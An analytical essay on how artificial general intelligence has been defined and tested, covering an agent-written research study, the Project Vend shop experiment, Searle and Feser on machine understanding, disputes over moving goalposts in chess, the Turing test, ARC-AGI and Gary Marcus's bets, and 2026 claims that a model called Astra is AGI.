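The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

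The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors', but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

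The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

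This is a small study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. The original authors had worked for months, and many good researchers couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. Developers have released stronger models since.

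The rejections count against a claim that a system matches experts at everything, but not against a claim that it matches typical people, since most adults could never write such a paper. The agents' habits are more worrying for ordinary work, because an employee who answers serious criticism with caveats and stops with half the budget unspent will do badly at many jobs much easier than research.

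*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such job. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, which made Butter-Bench. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

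In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had mostly stopped the losses, but staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, and the agents responded enthusiastically until somebody mentioned a 1958 American law against trading in onion futures.

Kirgis and colleagues' study and the shop both tested open-ended work through a computer, so screen-based tests can include this kind of work, but testers have to give up cheap, automatic marking. A shop's profit is easy to measure, but it may take months to reveal a bad manager. Research has to be judged by experts, who may spend days on each paper. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but they saw only bad papers in this study, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

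### Understanding and imitation

A critic could accept that a system was reliable, kept learning and ran a profitable shop, and still deny that it was intelligent. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives the best-known argument for this position. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the book prescribes. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program likewise only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

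Some critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. His critics think this answer relies too much on intuition, because no one could memorise a rule book of that size, and we can't easily imagine what doing so would be like.

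The philosopher Edward Feser recently applied a similar argument to AGI. He was answering a comment in Nature in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that present-day AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards (described in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their view to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of how it works and what it does, not what it is made of.

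Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that an imitation of intelligence could also satisfy this definition. A miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" can't use that definition to rule out fool's gold. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. Skill at mathematics or language results from that capacity but isn't the same thing. He also calls the definition circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". Definitions that define cognitive tasks as those that need no physical action avoid that problem.

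The comparison with gold only partly supports Feser. Pyrite looks like gold, but it is much lighter and shatters under a hammer, so a miner can tell them apart with more tests. By the same reasoning, a wider range of tasks should expose an imitation of intelligence. Feser doesn't think it would, because his case rests on how computers work. He argues that they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so more data can only make the simulation more convincing. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the trick, because we know that conjurors use sleight of hand.

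This reasoning seems to rule out human understanding too, since brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings. One of Feser's readers asks how people learn what words mean, given that they too have only physical evidence to learn from. Searle's answer was that brains, unlike programs, have a biological power to produce understanding. Feser has argued elsewhere that the human intellect isn't wholly physical. Someone who accepts neither answer has little reason to treat the computer differently from the brain.

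No test at a screen could settle this, and adding a robot wouldn't help, because the argument would also apply to the robot's computer. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people accept that language models have passed Turing's test and still deny that they are intelligent. Another reader asked Feser whether there is anything specific that computers will never do because they lack intelligence. Feser's article doesn't name anything. If there is no such thing, no score could count for or against his view.

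Defenders of a definition by capability can reply that they aren't trying to tell intelligence from imitation. The first of DeepMind's principles concerns only what a system can do. One of Feser's readers argues that behaviour is what matters in practice, because computers that could do any human job or develop weapons that wipe out humanity would have enormous consequences whether or not they were really intelligent. This is a good defence of the definition, but it limits what people who use the definition can claim. If Feser is right, a machine could qualify as an AGI and do the work of every bookkeeper in the world without understanding what a debt is.

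## When a test is passed and then replaced, have the goalposts moved?

People who define AGI by what a system can do are often accused of moving the goalposts. A machine passes a test, someone says the test never measured intelligence, and a harder test replaces it. Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for success because a system has met it. Only some replacements fit that description.

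### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics replied that this wasn't thinking. This pattern is now called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had summed it up in about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." If that were the definition, no machine could ever be intelligent, because any ability it gained would stop counting as intelligence.

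Alan Turing suggested in a 1948 report that people see less intelligence in a thing's behaviour once they can explain or predict it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine was intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer Deni Ellis Béchard makes the modern version of the complaint. He thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. That's probably true of their first impressions, but someone from 1995 who employed one of these systems for a month might notice that it forgot their instructions overnight, and nobody had thought through a standard based on a demonstration.

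The AI effect is also easy to exaggerate, because those who said a task would be impressive are often not the people who dismiss it once a machine has done it. If one researcher says that chess requires intelligence and another says 40 years later that it doesn't, neither has moved the goalposts. To show that someone has, you need to compare what the same person or organisation said before and after the result.

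### Four kinds of change

A driving school could change its tests for several reasons, and they don't all deserve the same criticism.

- **The test was only a necessary condition.** Pupils who pass the theory test still have to take a practical one. The school never said that theory was enough.
- **Someone passed without the ability.** A pupil memorised leaked answers, so the school writes new questions.
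- **The school raised the bar without a reason.** An examiner who dislikes a pupil adds a reverse park on ice after the pupil has passed everything else.
- **The school lowered the bar.** It drops the practical test and advertises a higher pass rate.

The best way to tell these apart is to look at what people said before the result was known. A driving school that announced both tests in advance can't fairly be accused of inventing the second to keep someone off the road. Accusations of cheating are harder to judge, because nobody can list every shortcut in advance.

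In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 suggests a check for such cases, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, which is whether a revision predicts anything new. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to fit each new observation, but the circles predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers added an unseen planet and worked out where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Similarly, someone who says that a machine passed a test by a shortcut should be able to name another task that it will fail as a result.

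It also helps to check whether people meet the new criterion. If most people would fail it, a machine's failure isn't evidence that the machine lacks the breadth of human ability.

### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were developing a chess program, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, hardly anyone thought IBM had done more than build a strong chess machine. This looks like a clear case of moving the goalposts.

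But in the same 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon allowed that someone might find a trick that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, very effective but nothing like the human method. A machine that used it could play excellent chess without improving anyone's understanding of how people think. They saw no sign of such a trick at the time. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, arguably used one. Anyone who refused to call it intelligent because its method was so unlike human thought was relying on a distinction almost 40 years old.

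The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has a weaker defence, because his prediction was wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

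Hofstadter changed his criterion after the result, so his earlier statements count against him. But his explanation is testable. If Deep Blue had bypassed thinking, it should have been useless at other things that require thought, and it was. It couldn't even have played draughts unless engineers reprogrammed it. If the same program had been good at planning a household budget, that would have weakened his explanation.

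So Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind about chess, but his prediction was still wrong. Similar claims are less credible now that a thoughtful expert has been wrong about which task would require general intelligence. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to keep something special for humans.

### The Turing test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They used Turing's three-player arrangement, in which an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. The 284 participants, some students and some recruited online, played 1,023 games.

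Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. The figure for Meta's LLaMa 3.1 was 56 per cent, which was not clearly different from chance. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 21 per cent.

Interrogators correctly told GPT-4.5 from a human only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's prediction, though this came 25 years later than he expected. Scientific American notes that the result barely made the news.

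Turing gave his figures of five minutes and 70 per cent as a forecast, not as a pass mark for thinking, so people who were unimpressed by the result weren't necessarily moving his goalposts. Many objections to the test were also decades old. Searle had published his Chinese room argument in 1980, and ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had been alarmed in the 1960s by how readily people confided in a program that mostly turned their own sentences into questions. Some people who took the test seriously had also asked for a harder version. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet in 2002 on whether a computer would pass by 2029, their rules specified two-hour interviews.

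A further reason for caution is that the 73 per cent was for a version of GPT-4.5 that Jones and Bergen had told to act like a shy young person who used slang and knew about internet culture. Without those instructions, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 only 36 per cent of the time. The instructions can't have made the model much more intelligent, so the game must depend heavily on manner. Someone who thinks five minutes of small talk is too easy a test can also check this by giving experienced interrogators an hour with the same model.

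Even so, someone who said before 2025 that passing Turing's test would settle the matter, and who now says it doesn't, has moved the goalposts unless they can explain what they have learned since.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize has replaced its own test twice. It had little choice, since a saturated test is of little use, but a new version also lets people keep saying that AGI hasn't arrived.

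| Version | Launched | What the system has to do | Low scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | infer the rule behind a puzzle from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | solve harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules | about 3% (o3, 2025) | close to human level after about a year |
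| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | play games without instructions | below 1% (best models at launch) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (Astra, September 2026) |

OpenAI's o3 earned the higher of its two scores on the first version by using far more computing power. Astra's scores differ because of the harness. If we count the higher one, top models took about five years to do well on the first version, one year on the second and just over five months on the third.

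Chollet, who designed the original puzzles, was already cautious in 2019 about what solving them would mean. When ARC Prize published o3's scores in December 2024, he wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that he didn't think o3 was AGI. He already knew the result when he wrote this, so it is weak evidence on its own. But he also predicted from early data that o3 might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which wasn't out yet, while a smart person would score over 95. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was weaker than the one tested in December, scored about 3 per cent.

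gus1365199, writing before Astra, compares this approach to the search for Neptune. Each version of ARC-AGI comes with an account of what current systems lack and a way to find out whether they have acquired it. A critic who merely denied that AI was intelligent after every success would have nothing similar to offer. The comparison is a bit generous, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, so it isn't surprising when AI does badly at first. If designers can always find one more such task, the series could go on forever.

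In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, passing each version of the test is necessary for AGI, and the series should end when no one can create such tasks.

ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its refusal to call Astra an AGI is consistent with that warning. However, ARC Prize was less careful elsewhere. Before Astra, it wrote on another page that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once a system matches the learning efficiency of humans. When it released its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it added: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

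Astra then beat the human baseline, using 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed people on this measure. A reader who had taken the line about the receipt seriously could fairly complain.

ARC Prize still has the better argument. Its definition of AGI covers every skill that people can acquire, so a system that can't learn games that people can learn isn't an AGI. Learning the games isn't enough to make a system an AGI, because it might still be unable to learn other skills. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, says in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole. But ARC Prize partly invited the misunderstanding by putting "AGI" in the test's name and treating low scores as proof that AGI hadn't arrived.

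ARC Prize's next test may be harder to defend. The organization says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to help make the next. Most people have never made an important innovation, and nobody can redesign their own brain. Such a test might be very useful, but a system that failed it could still have all the abilities of an ordinary person. If ARC Prize cited that failure as evidence that AGI hadn't arrived, it would be demanding more than its own definition requires.

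### Gary Marcus's lists

Critics have accused Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts since he offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* (The Intrinsic Perspective), asked what such a bet was worth "when the goalposts are being ever moved". Marcus has since endorsed two more standards.

| Date | Standard | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|
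| 2022 | five tasks, including cooking in any kitchen | any three by 2029 |
| December 2024 | ten tasks, none of them physical | any eight by the end of 2027 |
| October 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of ten abilities | 100 per cent |

The 2022 list drew a good deal of support. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's $100,000, and other experts brought the total to $500,000, though Musk never responded (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Goertzel thought that passing the tests would be real progress, and Legg told Marcus that he was happy with the accompanying definition of AGI. Marcus made one later change, in June 2024, when he specified that a single system had to do all three tasks and marked this as a clarification. The change seems fair, because he had already called AGI "general".

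The second list comes from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus and Brundage kept all the original tasks except cooking. They dropped cooking so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robots, which Brundage had followed less closely. The new tasks are learning almost any video game within hours, writing accurate obituaries, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize.

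Each task may use up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome. If AI manages eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. Those odds are fair only if Brundage has about a 91 per cent chance of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance.

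The 2024 list sets a much higher standard than the 2022 list. A system could have won the 2022 bet by following films and novels and cooking dinner, which many adults can do. On the 2024 list, a system that completed the other seven tasks would still lose unless it also wrote a Pulitzer-quality book or an Oscar-quality screenplay, or made a Nobel-quality discovery. One reader commented at the time that these three tasks went well beyond AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Forecasters on the same Metaculus page gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. Some of the gap between 96 and 17 per cent is due to the extra two years, but much of it must reflect the harder list.

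The charge became more specific after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so and accused him of settling a scientific question "by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang offered no definition. But it says that Marcus helped write the 2025 definition and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

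Forrester's chronology is misleading. Marcus agreed to the ten tasks almost a year before the 2025 definition came out and 20 months before Astra, so he can't have invented them to exclude Astra. The better criticism is that he has publicly stated several standards and can choose the hardest one when a new model appears. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned summary of the dispute, reports that Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks.

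That count doesn't show that Astra falls short of AGI. Marcus and Brundage wrote that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, but they didn't say that a lower score would rule it out. They also said they took the tasks from two essays, one about AGI and one about intelligence on a par with leading humans. If Marcus treats the list as a set of requirements for AGI, the terms of the bet don't support him.

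However, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argued that Astra fell short of conventional definitions and that good results on particular benchmarks don't show general ability. Three days before Huang's announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, had called the model impressive but predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He expected it to do best where software can check the answers. Anyone can test those predictions, so he wasn't just denying whatever had happened.

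### Who lowered the bar?

Marcus says that other people have moved the goalposts but he hasn't. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he points out that he still uses the same definition of AGI, which requires flexibility, generality and at least human resourcefulness and reliability. He dates this definition to May 2023, but it was already in his 2022 letter to Musk, so he has used it for a year longer than he claims. The definition is also vague enough to stay the same while the tests he uses to apply it get much harder.

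Marcus accuses others of lowering the standard for AGI. Some replaced mental flexibility with economic value, which separate programs could provide one job at a time. The reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI went further by defining AGI in terms of profit, and by that standard, he says, iPhones achieved AGI long ago. He also thinks Agüera y Arcas and Norvig fitted their definition to whatever AI could already do. He warned against settling for a machine that "beats most (untrained) humans most of the time", a standard he considers less ambitious than his own.

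Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Beating untrained people most of the time is a lower standard, since a machine that did so could still be too unreliable for many jobs. But OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, four years before Marcus published his definition, so the charter can't be a retreat from that definition. Before any of this, the field had lowered the standard in another way by dropping physical tasks, and Marcus and Brundage also left them out of their bet.

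Forrester's definition of AGI shows that setting criteria in advance doesn't make them good ones. The company published its criteria in August 2025, and they include learning new skills, working with people and building software tools. It divided AGI into four stages and now says that Astra has just reached the first, "competent AGI". Forrester clearly didn't adjust the criteria to suit Astra, but the first stage only requires a system to work effectively in one field under close supervision, which isn't what most people mean by "general".

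### Close to a vague boundary

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that a vague boundary matters more as you get closer to it. In 2006 nobody needed to know exactly where AGI began, because every program was obviously a long way from it. Toner has similarly argued that "AGI" was a more useful word when the systems it described were far away. She thinks today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

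This means the goalposts will inevitably seem to move at times. People who never had to decide whether AGI requires a lasting memory now have to, because some systems can write a legal brief but can't remember the client. Their answers will be new, but may spell out something they had always assumed. gus1365199 gives an example from a class on friendship with AI. One student had friends she knew only through text. Chatbots, which she could never meet in person, made her realise that she had always expected to meet these friends if they happened to be nearby.

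There is no reliable way to tell a condition someone had always assumed from one they have just made up, but the first kind should at least apply to people too. A student who would feel hurt if a human friend visited her town without telling her isn't inventing that expectation to exclude machines.

### Criteria that go out of date

One could avoid all this by setting criteria and never changing them. The forecasting website Metaculus did roughly that in 2020, when it opened two questions about when AGI would arrive. Each question requires a single system to meet four conditions.

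| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a typed Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who try to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun to resolve | at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects |
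| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% at the first attempt on interview-level problems from the APPS programming test |
| Game or physical task | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, using a robot |
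| Forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The dates are the median forecasts on Metaculus's list of AGI questions in late July 2026, before Astra. The first question had about 1,800 forecasters and the second about 1,900.

These criteria protect forecasters from anyone who wants to change the rules after a result, but several are now out of date. The Loebner Prize no longer exists. The limit on SAT papers made sense when researchers trained a system for each exam. Language models train on a large part of the internet, so a leading model's training data very probably includes more than ten SAT papers, and outsiders can't check. A strict judge might therefore never accept any language model, however good it is at mathematics.

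Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim circulating in March 2026 that systems had met every condition for weak AGI except the Atari game. The forecasting question requires a single model to meet all the conditions, but the claim relies on three: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. A newer model could probably match all three results, but someone would still have to test it on the 1984 Atari game under the right conditions, so the forecast date may now depend partly on whether anyone makes the effort.

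Metaculus's question about the first general AI system also relies on a test that contains errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the official key. A system that knew virology perfectly could score below the required 75 per cent in that subject because some of its correct answers would be marked wrong. Metaculus's administrators can interpret the rules sensibly, but fixed criteria were supposed to make such judgement unnecessary.

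Assembling the model Ferrari is the only one of the eight conditions that requires a robot. In 2020 it must have seemed natural to expect this of a general AI. Most definitions now leave out physical work, so the 2032 date can't be compared directly with forecasts based on them. If robots' hands improve more slowly than everything else, the question could stay open for years after machines have taken over most office work.

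## Has any system met these definitions, and is the term still useful?

Nobody appears to have evaluated GPT-6 Astra on the Metaculus conditions or on most other proposed tests for AGI. Several prominent people have still said that AGI is here. The dates they give for its arrival range from 2023 to September 2026, mostly because they define it differently.

### General since 2023

The oldest of these claims comes from a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who were impressed that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas defended the claim again to Musser in September 2026, saying that AGI arrived when machines acquired language.

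He accepts that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on a single task. But he thinks the model's task, predicting the next word of a text, is special because doing it for a recipe, a proof or a family quarrel requires some knowledge of cooking, mathematics or people. He calls language "AGI-complete", adapting computer scientists' term for a problem whose solution could be used to solve all the others in its class.

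Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people. Brain damage can destroy someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. That may be so, but GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery and none for storing new memories, so at least one human ability did not develop along with language.

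If AGI means breadth alone, as he thinks, he was right in 2023. But then knowing that AGI has arrived does very little to help an employer judge whether a system can do a job.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks set a higher standard in the February 2026 Nature comment that Feser criticised. They require a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They think existing systems meet this standard because it doesn't require perfection or expertise in every field, which no person has either.

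Goldfeder and colleagues read the comment as claiming that language alone is enough for intelligence, and they answer with the coffee test, which requires a system to adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen. But making coffee isn't a cognitive task in the usual sense, so failing the test wouldn't refute Chen and his co-authors. A better reason for doubt came a month later, when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 and the best models scored below 1 per cent on games that members of the public had learned without instructions. One family of games can't refute a claim about "almost all" tasks, but the claim also remains unconfirmed because nobody has measured what share of human cognitive tasks the models could do.

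### What Brockman and Huang meant

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he called AGI "blurry" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

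He came closest to defining AGI when he described computer use, in which the AI works through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. R&D World reported that earlier in 2026, when he thought OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, he told an interviewer that AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer, though still unevenly. At the launch he said that computer use could count as the start of the AGI era, according to Fortune (2026). He explained to Stratechery that AI systems had until then needed a purpose-built connector for each piece of software, and that much software offers nothing to connect to. An AI that can use the screen doesn't need these connectors.

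The relevant evidence for this standard is Astra's score of 72.6 per cent on a subset of OSWorld 2.0. Even with partial credit, that score is hard to reconcile with completing "almost any" task.

Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a contortion. Brockman's view fits a definition based on what a system can do, but someone still has to show that a system with notes learns a job as a new employee would.

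Reports conflict about which definition Jensen Huang had in mind when he said AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes to him the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans", but the charter's definition doesn't use those words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no particular definition, test or threshold in what he said. That reading fits the interview better.

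Brockman's other remarks make it doubtful that he was announcing a finding. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

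Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September without defining the term. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra, but fairly adds that none of this makes the claim false.

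Huang had said in March that AGI was already here, but he was using a definition supplied by the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Fortune (2026) describes as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang had in mind an app that became hugely popular for a short time and then faded. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. The September claim therefore can't be assumed to use the March definition, and without a definition it can't be checked.

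Financial markets reacted little. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the economist Basil Halperin's view that AGI would show up in real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers should have to offer them higher interest. This is a clever test of whether investors expect an economic transformation, but it doesn't measure what Astra can do. Investors might be wrong, or they might expect employers to take decades to adopt a system that could already do the work.

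### Reservations about Astra

ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports, which leaves open the possibility that Astra qualifies. Marcus similarly complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester.

Toby Walsh went further, telling Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't. This is much the same as Legg's search for failures, and anyone with access to Astra can try it. A handful of such failures would count against Astra under Walsh's standard of "all", but not under the "almost all" of Chen and his co-authors.

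Ben Goertzel uses Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd objection, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be an AGI on most definitions. Presumably he was talking only about the jobs he gives it. His more serious complaint, that it lacks a creative spark, is difficult to test. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues tried with the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Designers of language models often can't explain the models' outputs, good or bad, so Astra might pass without satisfying Goertzel.

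Independent test results were also less favorable to Astra than OpenAI's own figures. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Compared with its predecessor, Astra invented answers less often on a knowledge test (51 per cent against 92), but did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value and on customer support for banks. The last two results are relevant to definitions of AGI based on paid work.

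Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tests, and in the version it announced on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead. The models hadn't changed in those four days. A single number for general ability depends on which tasks someone chose to include, even when that person has no stake in the result.

OpenAI does have a stake. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of the launch announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers on an internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI hadn't even disclosed how many questions that test contained. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that companies are still changing the model, harness and marking in the last hours before a launch.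 Even so, outsiders can't check a figure without knowing the test conditions.

### Astra against each definition

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published its comparison on 10 September. The comparison lists tests from Turing's game onwards and what Astra has done on each. The society found that Astra's results cover several of the abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

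The society also warns against crediting one model with another's results. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then helped put it into a form that software can check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

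Without this rule, a company could meet each condition of a definition with a different model and claim to have built AGI, even though no single model met them all. The society's own table combines results from different models in this way. Its entry for Astra on Turing's game and the Lovelace Test is "Prior GPT evidence", which means the results came from older models, so under the society's rule Astra hasn't taken either test.

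The table below applies the rule to the main definitions. "Met" means that published results show Astra satisfies the definition, "unmet" means they show it doesn't, and "untested" means they aren't enough to tell.

| Definition | What a system must do | Published evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | pass for a person in typed conversation | none; GPT-4.5 did so in 2025 | Untested |
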